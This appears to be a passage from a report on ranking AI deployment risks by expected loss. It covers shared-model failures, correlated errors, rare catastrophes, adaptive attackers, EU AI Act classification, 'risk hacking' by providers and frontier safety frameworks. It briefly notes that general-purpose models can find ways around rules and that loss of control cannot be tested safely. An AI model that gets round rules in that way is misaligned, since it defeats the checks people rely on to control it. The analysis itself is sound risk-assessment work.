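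Some measures work only as a pair. An alarm that reports unusual actions by the water-plant agent has no value if nobody is on duty to respond, and a night operator can't respond to events that no alarm reports. An analyst who valued each measure separately would reject both, even if together they prevented most of the loss.

de la Barra, Salo and colleagues (2025), in *Fortifying critical infrastructure networks with multicriteria portfolio decision analysis*, use two railway switches on parallel routes to show the effect of overlap. Each has a 10% chance of failing, and trains are blocked only if both fail, so the chance of a blockage is 1%. Making either switch perfectly reliable removes the whole risk. Doing the same to the other switch costs money and achieves nothing, but a list would give both jobs the same high score.

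De la Barra and colleagues' main case is Siilinjärvi station in Finland, where 22 switches connect lines in three directions. They assumed that each switch has a 1% chance of failing in a maintenance period and that strengthening it halves that chance. There are about 35,400 ways to strengthen up to five switches. They removed every set for which another set was at least as good at the same or lower cost, whatever the relative importance of the three connections, and 163 remained. Using traffic data to rank the connections reduced the number to 70. None of the 70 made every connection at least 96% reliable. A separate search with this requirement found two sets that met it, each strengthening five switches.

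For each budget, they then calculated the share of the remaining sets that include each switch, which they call the *core index*. Switches that appear in every set are safe choices, while those that appear in none can wait. The recommendations also depend on the choice of aims. When they required a minimum reliability for each connection, one switch recommended for a budget of five dropped out, and two others became important even at small budgets. Another switch looked important on standard measures of its position in the network but was worth strengthening only if many others were strengthened too.

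The recommended sets stayed the same when the researchers raised the failure probability from 1% to as much as 5%, or assumed that strengthening a switch divided its failure probability by up to five. This suggests an analyst can sometimes choose well with poor probability estimates. However, the researchers changed the failure probabilities of all 22 switches together and gave every measure the same cost. The result doesn't show what happens if one switch is ten times as likely to fail as expected, which is the kind of error that matters for the water-plant agent.

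The same problem arises in deciding which asset matters most. *Sometimes There Is No "Most-Vital" Arc*, a 2013 paper by Alderson, Brown, Cox and colleagues, traces the idea of a "most vital" link to studies of how much military material the Soviet railways could carry. It shows that no simple rule of thumb can identify that link, even in a simple model of flow through a network. The parallel switches show why scoring assets individually can fail. Losing either switch blocks no trains, so each looks unimportant alone, but losing both closes the route.

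The cost of one safeguard can also depend on which others are bought. *Digitalizing the Determination of Railway Infrastructure Intervention Programs* (Burkhalter and Adey, 2022) describes how railways can save money and reduce disruption by doing neighbouring jobs during one closure. Managers usually plan this by hand, using experience and simple rules. In the AI example, suppose the safeguards for the coding agent and the summariser both need the same €0.2 million logging system, and each safeguard's price already includes it. Once the organisation has bought the first safeguard, the second costs only €0.1 million more, and its benefit-cost ratio rises from 1 to 3.

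*Determination of Risk-Reducing Intervention Programs for Railway Lines* (2018) tested how much such simplifications matter on a fictional line with eight track sections, a bridge, two switches and two signals. One model treated each asset as if all the others were working, while another allowed any of them to fail together. The models led to different recommended work and significantly different estimates of its net benefit. All the versions still produced useful results, and the more accurate ones were more complex.

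Five safeguards can be combined into only 32 possible sets, so an analyst can compare all of them in a spreadsheet. With one possible safeguard for each of the VA's 215 high-impact uses, the number of sets would have 65 digits. A practical compromise is to rank the safeguards by benefit-cost ratio, then look for interactions among those near the budget cutoff and among those that share a supplier, a reviewer or software. This won't guarantee the best set, but it should catch the worst mistakes.

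### Regulators that ask for risk reduction per dollar

California already requires large gas and electricity companies to make calculations of this kind. A December 2018 decision by the state's Public Utilities Commission required them to score each risk by multiplying the likelihood of an event by its consequence, estimate how much a proposed measure would reduce the score, and divide that reduction by the measure's cost. The commission called the result *risk spend efficiency*. The risk score combined different kinds of harm, with at least 40% of the weight on safety.

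The score wasn't expressed in dollars, so it could show which of two measures reduced more risk per dollar but not whether either was worth buying. It would have ranked the coding agent's safeguard first and the nurses' check last, but it wouldn't have shown that the check costs more than it saves. In December 2022 the commission adopted a method that values the consequences in dollars and compares them with the cost. The companies don't have to choose measures strictly in order of efficiency. They can consider staffing, construction times and legal requirements, but they must explain their choices.

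Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, applies a similar idea to a whole network. It sets companies targets for the risk they must remove by replacing or repairing equipment, with risk measured as an expected loss in pounds. A company can replace a different transformer from the one it planned if the total reduction in risk is large enough. This lets companies choose better replacements and repairs as new evidence arrives, but it also gives them a reason to exaggerate the risk of equipment they want to replace. Local electricity networks must calculate risk with a common method, which limits how much they can exaggerate.

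## Rare catastrophes, shared failures and deliberate attack

An estimate of expected loss is only as accurate as the analyst's list of events and their probabilities. Deployments that share a model can all fail at once, the worst losses may be too rare to appear in any record, and attackers change their targets when defences change. In each case, multiplying last year's failure rates by typical losses can give the wrong total and rank the deployments incorrectly.

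### Deployments that fail together

In the British bridge model, Lamb and colleagues attribute 76% of the expected disruption to simultaneous closures on two or more stretches of line. These account for 8,272 of the 10,954 journeys lost per day, with pairs of closures responsible for 7,773. They warn that a model that left out the tendency of rivers to flood together would underestimate the risk.

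The 76% may be too high. In the median simulated flood, single closures account for 1,812 lost journeys a day and pairs for 4,113. The pairs come from the 19 busiest stretches, and closing any one of them alone would lose more than 50,000 journeys a day. The total for single closures can be as low as 1,812 only if the 19 chances of closure add up to less than 3.7%. If the stretches fail independently in a given flood, as the model assumes, the chance of two closing together is then below 0.07%. Closing a pair would have to lose over 6 million journeys a day to contribute 4,113, and the whole network carries only about 4.7 million. The published breakdown therefore doesn't seem to fit the model's stated assumptions, although closing two routes together can clearly do more damage than the two closures would do separately.

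Several deployments failing together from one shared source is a *common-cause failure*. Suppose an organisation has 100 deployments, each with a 1% chance of failing in a year, and the loss in units is the square of the number that fail. A loss might grow this way because staff can cover for one broken tool but not for dozens. If n is the number of deployments, p is the chance that one fails and p₂ is the chance that two particular deployments both fail, then:

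Expected loss = np + n(n − 1)p₂

Independent failures: 100 × 0.01 + 9,900 × 0.0001 = 1.99 units

One shared model fails them all: 100 × 0.01 + 9,900 × 0.01 = 100 units

On average, one deployment fails per year in both cases, but the expected loss is 50 times as large when the deployments share a model. Even a small risk of shared failure matters. If the model has a 0.1% chance of causing all 100 deployments to fail at once, and separate faults bring each deployment's total chance of failure to 1%, the expected loss is about 12 units.

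Grouping failures doesn't change their average number, so a common cause changes the expected loss only if failures do disproportionately more (or less) damage when they happen together. In that case, the best correction is to give the shared model its own line in the ranking. Without that line, a list of 100 deployments, each with an expected loss of 0.01 units, would not show that making their failures independent could save 98 units a year.

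### Whether different models fail separately

An organisation can try to avoid common causes of failure by buying from several suppliers, but those suppliers may depend on the same infrastructure. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages at about the same time. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but that simultaneous outages of all three are unusual. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reported that OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure issue. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "compute partners".

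Anthropic may have been one of them. Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that Anthropic rents a SpaceX data centre for $1.25 billion a month. No public information had confirmed a common cause when Xinhua published its report, so the overlap could have been a coincidence. Still, a hospital that kept Grok as a backup for Claude would have lost both that morning. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, an article on AI outages, distinguishes failures in the product, in the supplier's own routing and login systems, in the cloud provider and in the network. A second supplier protects against the first two, but against the others only if it uses a different cloud provider and network.

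Different models can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the wrong answers would have produced a match 33% of the time. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies.

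This weakens a common safeguard. Suppose a hospital runs two models and sends a case to a clinician whenever they disagree. Cases in which both models give the same wrong answer are dangerous because they are not sent to the clinician. For the same number of cases in which both models are wrong, the 60% figure would mean 1.8 times as many of these shared wrong answers as if wrong answers were random.

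Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring. Each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms' decisions were independent, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. In the simulation, about 20% got none. Some of them may have been poor candidates whom every firm was right to reject, so the 20% isn't an error rate.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even stronger agreement in forecasting. On 568 yes-or-no questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some of the answers had probably leaked into the training data. The measure also exaggerates how alike the models are, because it subtracts the outcome from each forecast. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors would vary only with the outcomes,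 which are the same for both.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a general version of this objection. Whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement the researcher would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions they compare. Hard questions produce shared errors even among models with nothing else in common. The objection matters when attributing the agreement to shared training data, but much less when calculating an expected loss, which depends on p₂, the chance that both models fail for any reason. An organisation can estimate p₂ by giving two models a sample of its own cases and counting how often both are wrong.

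Each team may still have good reason to choose the same model as the others. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with showing that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker yet leave the group worse off. Someone responsible for all the deployments therefore has to weigh the benefit of using a second model, even if it is slightly less accurate.

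### Losses too rare for the record

Losses have a *heavy tail* when very large ones are rare, but not rare enough to ignore. Suppose that each tenfold increase in the size of a loss makes it only five times rarer:

| Size of loss | Average frequency | Contribution to expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| €1 million | Once a year | €1 million |
| €10 million | Once in 5 years | €2 million |
| €100 million | Once in 25 years | €4 million |
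| €1 billion | Once in 125 years | €8 million |
| €10 billion | Once in 625 years | €16 million |

The expected loss is €31 million a year, and more than half of it comes from the rarest event. If losses occur independently, about 61% of ten-year records contain nothing above €10 million. Those records average about €3 million a year, a tenth of the true figure. A few others include a huge loss and greatly overstate the average. Many organisations pooling their records would get the right answer, but any one organisation's estimate will probably be too low.

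Pooling records therefore helps, provided the deployments are similar and don't all depend on the same model. Simulation can also make up for missing records, as 10,000 years of simulated floods did for the bridges. But neither method determines how extreme a loss the table should include. Another row, for a loss of €100 billion once in 3,125 years, would add €32 million and double the total.

For the most extreme harms, the probability is a guess. Suppose someone guesses that the coding agent in the earlier list of fictional deployments could contribute to a €10 trillion disaster once in a million years. That adds €10 million to its €4 million expected loss and moves it above the water-plant agent. A guess of once in 100,000 years would add €100 million and put the coding agent far ahead of every other deployment. Experience could hardly show which guess is better, because showing that the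 chance is below 1 in 100,000 a year would take about 300,000 years of use without a disaster.

Leaving the disaster out is also a guess, since it sets the probability to zero. The analyst can ask whether the other deployments could contribute to the same disaster. If all five could contribute equally, it adds the same amount to each and the order doesn't change. If only the coding agent could, the analyst can list the steps that would lead to the disaster and test some of them. Publishing the ranking with and without the disaster also lets readers see how much the ranking depends on that one estimate.

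### Forecasts of major AI harms

For the largest harms, forecasters' judgement may be the only source of a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey, held from 19 May to 10 June 2026, of AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). Respondents estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

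The survey also asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert's answers depended on how fast AI advances:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Ten per cent of the world's population is more than 800 million people, so a 1% chance of that many deaths by 2050 means at least 8 million expected deaths, and a 5% chance means at least 40 million. An event that just qualifies as a major harm, with 50 deaths and a 62% chance, means 31 expected deaths. In a ranking by expected deaths, the choice between slow and rapid progress would change the total by tens of millions, and the experts' disagreement with the public over the smaller event would hardly matter.

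The published figures are medians, but expected loss is calculated from a mean. If four experts said 0.1% and a fifth said 20%, the median would be 0.1% and the mean about 4%. One extreme forecaster can therefore set the priorities if the mean is used, but has no influence if the median is used. The forecasts run to 2050 and beyond, so nobody can yet check who is right, and they cover the whole world rather than any particular deployment.

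### Giving extra weight to the worst years

Even with reliable probabilities, an organisation may want to give a ruinous year more weight than it has in the average. Banks use two measures for this. *Value-at-risk* at 95% is the loss that an organisation will not exceed in 95% of years. *Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) at 95% is the average loss in the worst 5% of years. Touzet and colleagues point out that value-at-risk gives no information about losses beyond its cutoff.

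Suppose deployment A loses €10 million every year, while deployment B loses €900 million in one year out of 100 on average and nothing in the others:

| Measure | Deployment A | Deployment B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | €10 million | €9 million | A |
| 95% value-at-risk | €10 million | €0 | A |
| 95% CVaR | €10 million | €180 million | B |

B's CVaR is €180 million because the €900 million loss occurs in one-fifth of its worst 5% of years. CVaR also reflects common causes when the loss is proportional to the number of failures. For the 100 deployments with a 1% chance of failing, the average number that fail in the worst 5% of years is 3.4 if they fail independently and 20 if they all rely on one model and fail together.

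CVaR doesn't make up for missing data. If B's record covers 20 quiet years, the CVaR calculated from it is zero, like the average. Eisenberg and Alderson similarly object that such measures require the analyst to have already listed every state of the system with its probability and consequence, which is impractical for a complex system. CVaR is most useful when an organisation understands its large losses fairly well and couldn't survive one. A government that can spread losses over many years and people has less reason to pay extra to avoid a bad year.

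Another approach is to limit how often large accidents may happen. A regulator might allow accidents that kill at least ten people no more than once in 100,000 years, and those that kill at least 100 no more than once in 10 million years. The second kind has ten times the deaths but must be 100 times rarer, so the rule is *risk-averse*, like the railway's higher value for preventing multiple deaths. The limit has to cover everything that could fail together, because an organisation could get around a limit on each deployment by splitting one deployment into ten.

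### Attackers who respond to defences

Attackers react to defences, so a probability estimated from past attacks can become wrong as soon as an organisation acts on it. Touzet and colleagues give the example of an AI system that detects fraudulent emails. An attacker who fails 100 times learns from those failures, so treating the attempts as independent underestimates the chance of an eventual success.

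Suppose a successful attack costs €10 million on deployment A and €8 million on deployment B. An attempt on either succeeds half the time. Attackers make one attempt a year and choose the target with the larger expected damage. The organisation can afford either to cut the success rate on A by 90% or to halve it on both.

| Protection | Expected damage from attacking A | Expected damage from attacking B | Attackers choose | Expected loss per year |
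|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €5 million | €4 million | A | €5 million |
| Protect A alone | €0.5 million | €4 million | B | €4 million |
| Protect both | €2.5 million | €2 million | A | €2.5 million |

All past attacks were on A, but if only A were protected, the attackers would switch to B. Protecting both would save two and a half times as much as protecting A alone. An analyst who assumed that the attacks would stay on A would protect only A, expecting this to cut the loss to €0.5 million.

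Expected loss still works for deliberate attacks if the analyst recalculates what attackers would choose to do against each set of defences, but that requires knowing what attackers want and what they can find out. Many attackers try the same low-effort method on everyone without studying their targets. For these attackers, past attack frequencies are a reasonable starting point until the method changes.

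Eisenberg and Alderson propose measures that replace the probability of attack with *possibility*, a score from 0 to 1 for how plausible an event is. The most plausible state, usually normal operation, scores 1. To combine possibilities, analysts take the largest instead of adding them as they would probabilities. The *adversarial measure* is the largest loss among the plausible events. The *safety measure* is the highest possibility of any event that crosses a chosen threshold of harm.

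Their example is a power system with four possible blackouts, which would lose 15, 20, 25 and 1,000 megawatt-hours (MWh). The probabilities are 7%, 5%, 4% and 0.1%, and the possibilities are 0.75, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.01. A planner can prevent one of them:

| Blackout prevented | Expected loss | Probability of losing 20 MWh or more | Adversarial measure: worst loss | Safety measure: highest possibility of losing 20 MWh or more |
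|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.05 MWh | 0.091 | 1,000 MWh | 0.5 |
| 15 MWh | **3.00 MWh** | 0.091 | 1,000 MWh | 0.5 |
| 20 MWh | 3.05 MWh | **0.041** | 1,000 MWh | 0.5 |
| 25 MWh | 3.05 MWh | 0.051 | 1,000 MWh | **0.25** |
| 1,000 MWh | 3.05 MWh | 0.090 | **25 MWh** | 0.5 |

Each measure favours preventing a different blackout, and Eisenberg and Alderson conclude that no single measure reveals all of a system's weaknesses. But the conflict here is mild, because preventing the largest blackout instead of the smallest raises the expected loss by only 0.05 MWh and cuts the worst loss from 1,000 to 25 MWh. Most planners who saw both measures would probably accept that trade.

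The adversarial measure ranks the water-plant agent first among the five fictional AI deployments, because one failure could cost €500 million. The safety measure's ranking depends on the threshold. With failure rates as a rough guide to possibility, it ranks the clinical triage tool first at a threshold of €100,000 and the water-plant agent first at €1 million.

The adversarial measure needs a limit on what counts as plausible, or the most extreme imaginable scenario would top every ranking. Engineers often set this limit as an attack budget, such as the loss of any two components. Eisenberg and Alderson warn that a slight change in this budget can produce a completely different set of critical components. Under the safety measure, preventing one of two equally possible events leaves the score unchanged, so a planner could wrongly conclude that the work was useless.

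For AI, an organisation could set the budget by what an attacker would control. It might assume that an outsider can make an agent do anything its permissions allow, then estimate the damage. This gives a sensible ranking for agents that read messages or web pages from strangers. For a tool that only trusted staff can reach, accidents may matter more, and assuming the worst case would rank the tool too high.

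### Absolute limits before a ranking

Touzet and colleagues reviewed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines and found that all five combine fixed requirements with probability estimates. They argue that advanced AI needs the same combination.

In nuclear power, engineers must show that a plant can withstand every severe accident on a fixed list, however unlikely. One is a sudden break in the cooling system combined with the worst single failure of a safety system. Engineers then use probabilities to examine thousands of other accident sequences. Aircraft designers must likewise show that a plane can still climb safely if an engine fails at the most critical point of take-off.

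The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant showed that fixed requirements aren't enough. It involved a series of equipment failures and human errors that were hard to predict with the traditional analysis. A list of required tests covers only the accidents that somebody thought to include. Probabilistic analysis is better at finding dangerous combinations of ordinary faults.

For AI, Touzet and colleagues go further and argue that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero. The nuclear and aviation rules guarantee only that a particular failure won't cause a disaster on its own, which is a more realistic aim. A plane that can climb after one engine fails may still crash if both fail.

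Touzet and colleagues also explain why even this is difficult for AI. General-purpose models can find ways around rules, and they can behave in too many ways for anyone to write a complete list of credible accidents. Nobody can safely test a loss of control directly. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems that developers can prove are safe.

An organisation doesn't have to wait for that research if it can put the limit outside the model. Physical dose limits, like those for the water-plant agent, hold whatever the agent does, and engineers can test them. Caps on an agent's payments work the same way. But limiting permissions does little when the harm comes from information, because the organisation can't control what people do with a harmful answer.

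A workable procedure would start with a *severity-first rule*, under which the organisation sorts deployments by how much harm they could cause before considering how likely that harm is. Any deployment that could cause unacceptable harm would need a barrier that works even if the model fails or comes under an attacker's control. The organisation would then rank all deployments by expected loss, including the risk that remains with the barriers in place and a separate line for each shared model.

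An absolute limit on losses reduces the influence of guessed probabilities, since nobody has to decide whether a disaster has a one-in-a-million or a one-in-100,000 chance of happening before requiring a barrier. But if the limit is €100 million, a deployment that could lose €101 million needs a barrier even if the loss is almost impossible, while one that could lose €99 million every few years is only ranked. If the limit is too low, barriers could use up money that would prevent more harm elsewhere. The case for an absolute limit is therefore strongest for a few harms that an organisation or a society couldn't recover from, when engineers can test the barrier without relying on the model.

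## How AI laws and company frameworks combine probability and severity

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. The way it sorts AI systems resembles a severity-first rule, although its definition would allow other methods too. The Act bans some uses of AI and requires providers (the companies that develop a system or put it on the market) to assess and reduce the risks of systems it classes as high-risk. It leaves most other systems largely unregulated. Gasiola and colleagues point out that neither the Act's impact assessment nor the later official guidance gives a method for calculating risk.

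### Four readings of the definition

Gasiola and colleagues compare four ways to combine probability and severity:

- *Expected risk* is the same quantity as expected loss. A system is high-risk if its expected loss exceeds a limit.
- *Balancing* starts from expected risk but also counts the benefits of the system's purpose, the risk that regulation would remove, and the cost of regulation to everyone involved.
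- *Severity first* sets a limit on severity. The regulator estimates probabilities only for systems above it.
- *Probability first* sets a limit on probability and considers severity afterwards.

They object to expected risk because it counts an extreme harm as a minimal risk if its probability is low enough. Two hypothetical systems show what happens under the other readings. A shopping assistant overcharges customers by $5 four million times a year, for an expected loss of $20 million. An agent that helps run a power grid has a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion blackout, for an expected loss of $2 million. Suppose the limits are $5 million a year for expected loss, $1 million per event for severity, and one event a year for probability.

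| Reading | Shopping assistant | Grid agent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected risk | High-risk | Not high-risk |
| Probability first, then expected risk | High-risk | Not high-risk |
| Severity first, then expected risk | Not high-risk | Not high-risk |
| Severity first, then high-risk unless the provider shows that harm is very unlikely | Not high-risk | High-risk, unless 1 in 5,000 counts as very unlikely |

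The rule in the third row covers neither system, because the assistant fails the severity test and the grid agent passes it but then falls below the same limit on expected loss as before. Testing severity first therefore helps with extreme harms only if the second step treats them more strictly, for example by making the provider prove that the harm is very unlikely.

Weighing the costs of regulation against its benefits could favor regulating either system. If regulating the assistant would cost its provider $15 million a year and prevent $10 million of overcharging, the cost would exceed the benefit. If regulating the grid agent would cost its provider $500,000 and halve the chance of a blackout, it would prevent $1 million of expected loss, twice its cost. The regulator would then regulate only the grid agent, although its expected loss is smaller.

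### Whether the Act puts severity first

Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act combines balancing with a severity-first approach. They base the severity-first part of this claim on three provisions. Article 5 bans the police from using real-time biometric identification, such as face recognition, in public places. They read this ban as depending only on how severely the practice interferes with people's rights, although the police must also weigh the probability of harm when they use an exception. Annex III lists uses whose harms would be severe, such as helping judges interpret the law, and these are high-risk by default. Article 6(3) then lets a provider take a listed system out of the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, and a low probability of harm can count towards meeting that condition.

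The face-recognition ban is weak evidence for their claim. Police interfere with people's privacy every time they scan everyone in a public square, so the probability of that harm is close to one. A regulator who used expected risk could also ban the practice.

Annex III is also hard to interpret because it lists the uses the legislators chose without showing how they weighed probability and severity. To add a use, the European Commission must find that the use poses at least as great a risk as those already listed, which requires judging both the probability and the severity of harm.

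The amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, provide better evidence. They ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. If a provider doesn't intend its system for this, the ban applies only when such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and either prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. Legislators chose these harms for their severity, and probability helps determine which systems the ban covers.

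"Severity first" therefore describes the order in which a provider meets the Act's questions well, but it explains less convincingly how the legislators drew up the original list.

The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Most of the duties for high-risk systems have not started yet. The July amendments postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices.

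The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply to those placed on the market before a cut-off date unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission plans to adopt a final version of the guidelines by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Secure Privacy.

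### Risk hacking

Providers carry out the Article 6(3) assessment themselves and have a financial interest in the result, which encourages the risk hacking that Gasiola and colleagues warn of. To get a system into a lower class, a provider could report the probability of harm per use instead of per year, or collect too little data to detect harm.

A provider could also report whichever end of the uncertainty range suits it. Suppose a provider finds three harms in 10,000 uses and expects a million uses next year. The best estimate is 300 harms, but the 95% interval runs from about 60 to 880. If the limit were 200 harms a year, the provider could get below it by reporting the lower end. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations, which would make selective reporting easier to spot.

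A system's class depends on its intended purpose, and the existing rules mainly address providers who try to lower the class by describing that purpose differently. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a provider can't market a system for almost any use and then exclude the high-risk ones in its terms of service. If the product's overall presentation promotes those uses, the system is high-risk.

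The guidelines also interpret the exceptions in Article 6(3) narrowly. The exceptions cover, for example, systems that do a narrow procedural task or improve work that a person has already finished. They never apply to a system that profiles people. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a legal blog post, adds that a provider can't lower a system's class just by requiring a person to be involved. This closes an obvious loophole, but it also means that the class can stay the same when the expected harm falls. In the scan-booking example, a clerk who caught nine in ten mistakes reduced the expected loss by 90%, but the clerk's approval alone wouldn't change the class under this rule.

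A provider that uses an exception must document its assessment before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. The EU's July amendments simplified registration but kept both duties. National authorities can ask to see the assessment.

None of these rules specifies which event a provider should count, how much data it should collect or which end of a range it should report. This gap matters less for classification than the warning about risk hacking implies, because a provider seeking a lower class mostly has to argue about what the system does, which an authority can check more easily than a small probability. The gap matters more once a system is classed as high-risk, because the provider then has to judge whether the risk remaining after its precautions is acceptable, and a favourable choice of data could make it appear so.

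### Capability thresholds at AI companies

Companies that develop the most advanced models publish their own rules for managing catastrophic risks, usually called *frontier safety frameworks*. Most of these set *capability thresholds*, which require the company to add certain protections if tests show that a model can do something dangerous. One threshold OpenAI has used is whether a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat.

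In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, such a threshold describes a hazard rather than a risk. It leaves out how many novices would try, how many would succeed despite the safeguards, and how many people they would harm. Companies use capability thresholds partly because they can test a model's abilities before release, but the other quantities depend on what people do after it.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could close much of the gap without new research. On governance, the median was 20% and the best practices combined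 would score 75%. On analysing and evaluating risk, the median was 17% and the best practices combined would score 39%, perhaps because the methods are still under development.

One criterion was whether a company defines its *risk tolerance*, the largest risk it will accept, in terms of probability and severity. All twelve scored below 25%. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. A measurable tolerance might be at most a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that the company's models cause 1,000 deaths. Outsiders could then argue whether the limit is too high, and would notice if the company raised it to 1 in 10,000. Some companies instead compare their risk with that of competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could let the whole industry lower its standards.

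The scores measure what the companies have written, which may differ from what the companies do. The criteria also follow an earlier proposal by some of the same researchers, so a low score partly reflects how far a framework departs from that proposal. The assessment dates from December 2025 and companies revise their frameworks, so some scores may be out of date. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification.

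California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. A violation is hard to prove when a company has promised only to "consider" pausing development, so the law may give companies a reason to promise less.

According to Stelling and colleagues, arguments that an advanced model is safe typically rest on its lack of dangerous capabilities, on safeguards that would prevent harm, or on evidence that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. An argument from limited capabilities goes out of date as models improve, so a risk that is low for this reason needs a new assessment with each more capable model. Similarly, a bridge that has met only small floods may have a low failure rate, but engineers wouldn't expect that rate to continue in larger floods.

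### The precedent from nuclear power

Nuclear regulators also began without using probabilities. They argued that physical barriers would contain the radiation from even the worst accident. In 1966, experts recognised that a melting core in a large reactor could break through those barriers. Regulators then had to argue that severe accidents were possible but very unlikely, which required estimates of their probability.

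The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first systematic attempt to supply them. It was intensely criticized, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study improved scrutiny even where its numbers were doubtful, because critics could dispute specific data and assumptions that had previously been implicit. It also found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures that regulators had concentrated on. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island developed from such events. The Commission later adopted a benchmark of less than one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years. At that limit, a hundred reactors would have one such accident a century on average.

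This is a good argument for publishing rough estimates of AI risk, but not for trusting them. Nuclear engineers could estimate the chance of an accident from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves. Wisakanto and colleagues note that modern AI systems don't divide into parts in this way, and that they may fail in new ways. A first estimate for AI may therefore be less accurate than the 1975 figures, and slower to improve.

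### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Wisakanto and colleagues nevertheless adapt the nuclear method, in six main steps:

1. The assessors choose how detailed the assessment will be and what period it covers, such as one year or five.
2. They go through the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to tools and data, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they ask what harm would become possible if that item were as strong as it plausibly could be and the rest stayed the same.
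3. They describe each harm as a chain of events. Some chains start with the system failing at a task, and others with it succeeding at a harmful one.
4. They give the outcome a severity level from 1 to 6. Level 1 starts at one death or $10 million of damage, and level 6 at 500 million deaths.
5. They estimate the chance of each event given the ones before it, multiply these chances, and place the result in one of nine likelihood bands, most of which span a factor of ten.
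6. A table converts severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9. The assessors record their evidence and assumptions throughout.

Suppose an assessor gives a 20% chance that a model can find a certain flaw in grid software. If it can, there is a 10% chance that somebody uses it for an attack, and each such attack has a 1% chance of killing about 1,000 people:

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000

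The table gives this a risk level of 4. If all three estimates were three times too low, the true chance would be 27 times as high, or about 1 in 185, but the risk level would rise only to 5. The broad bands keep the result stable when the inputs are guesses, but they also hide large differences.

Like the railway's risk matrices, the table can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. A 1 in 5 chance of 1,000 deaths (200 expected deaths) gets level 7, while a 1 in 5,000 chance of 5 million deaths (1,000 expected deaths) gets level 6.

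The final report card shows only the highest risk level in each group of scenarios, so twenty separate dangers at level 5 get the same level as one. When assessors still disagree after discussion, the method keeps their highest estimate. Both choices reduce the chance of overlooking a serious danger, but they make the levels unsuitable for calculating a benefit-cost ratio, which needs an average.

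Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on expert judgement and that another team might not reproduce them. The method is also at an early stage. The project's website, PRA for AI's *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, describes the accompanying workbook, released in November 2024, as an alpha version.

### A model of misuse in dollars

SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues carried out their assessment, has tried to estimate risk in dollars. It built nine models of cyberattacks by people who use AI. In each, the expected damage per year is the number of attackers multiplied by the number of attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the loss from each success.

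With invented numbers, 50 groups that each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and cause $500,000 of damage per success would cause:

50 × 20 × 0.02 × $500,000 = $10 million

Suppose AI increases the number of groups to 60, the attempts per group to 30 and the success rate to 3%:

60 × 30 × 0.03 × $500,000 = $27 million

No factor rises by more than 50%, but the expected damage almost triples. A capability threshold based only on the success rate would not reflect most of this increase.

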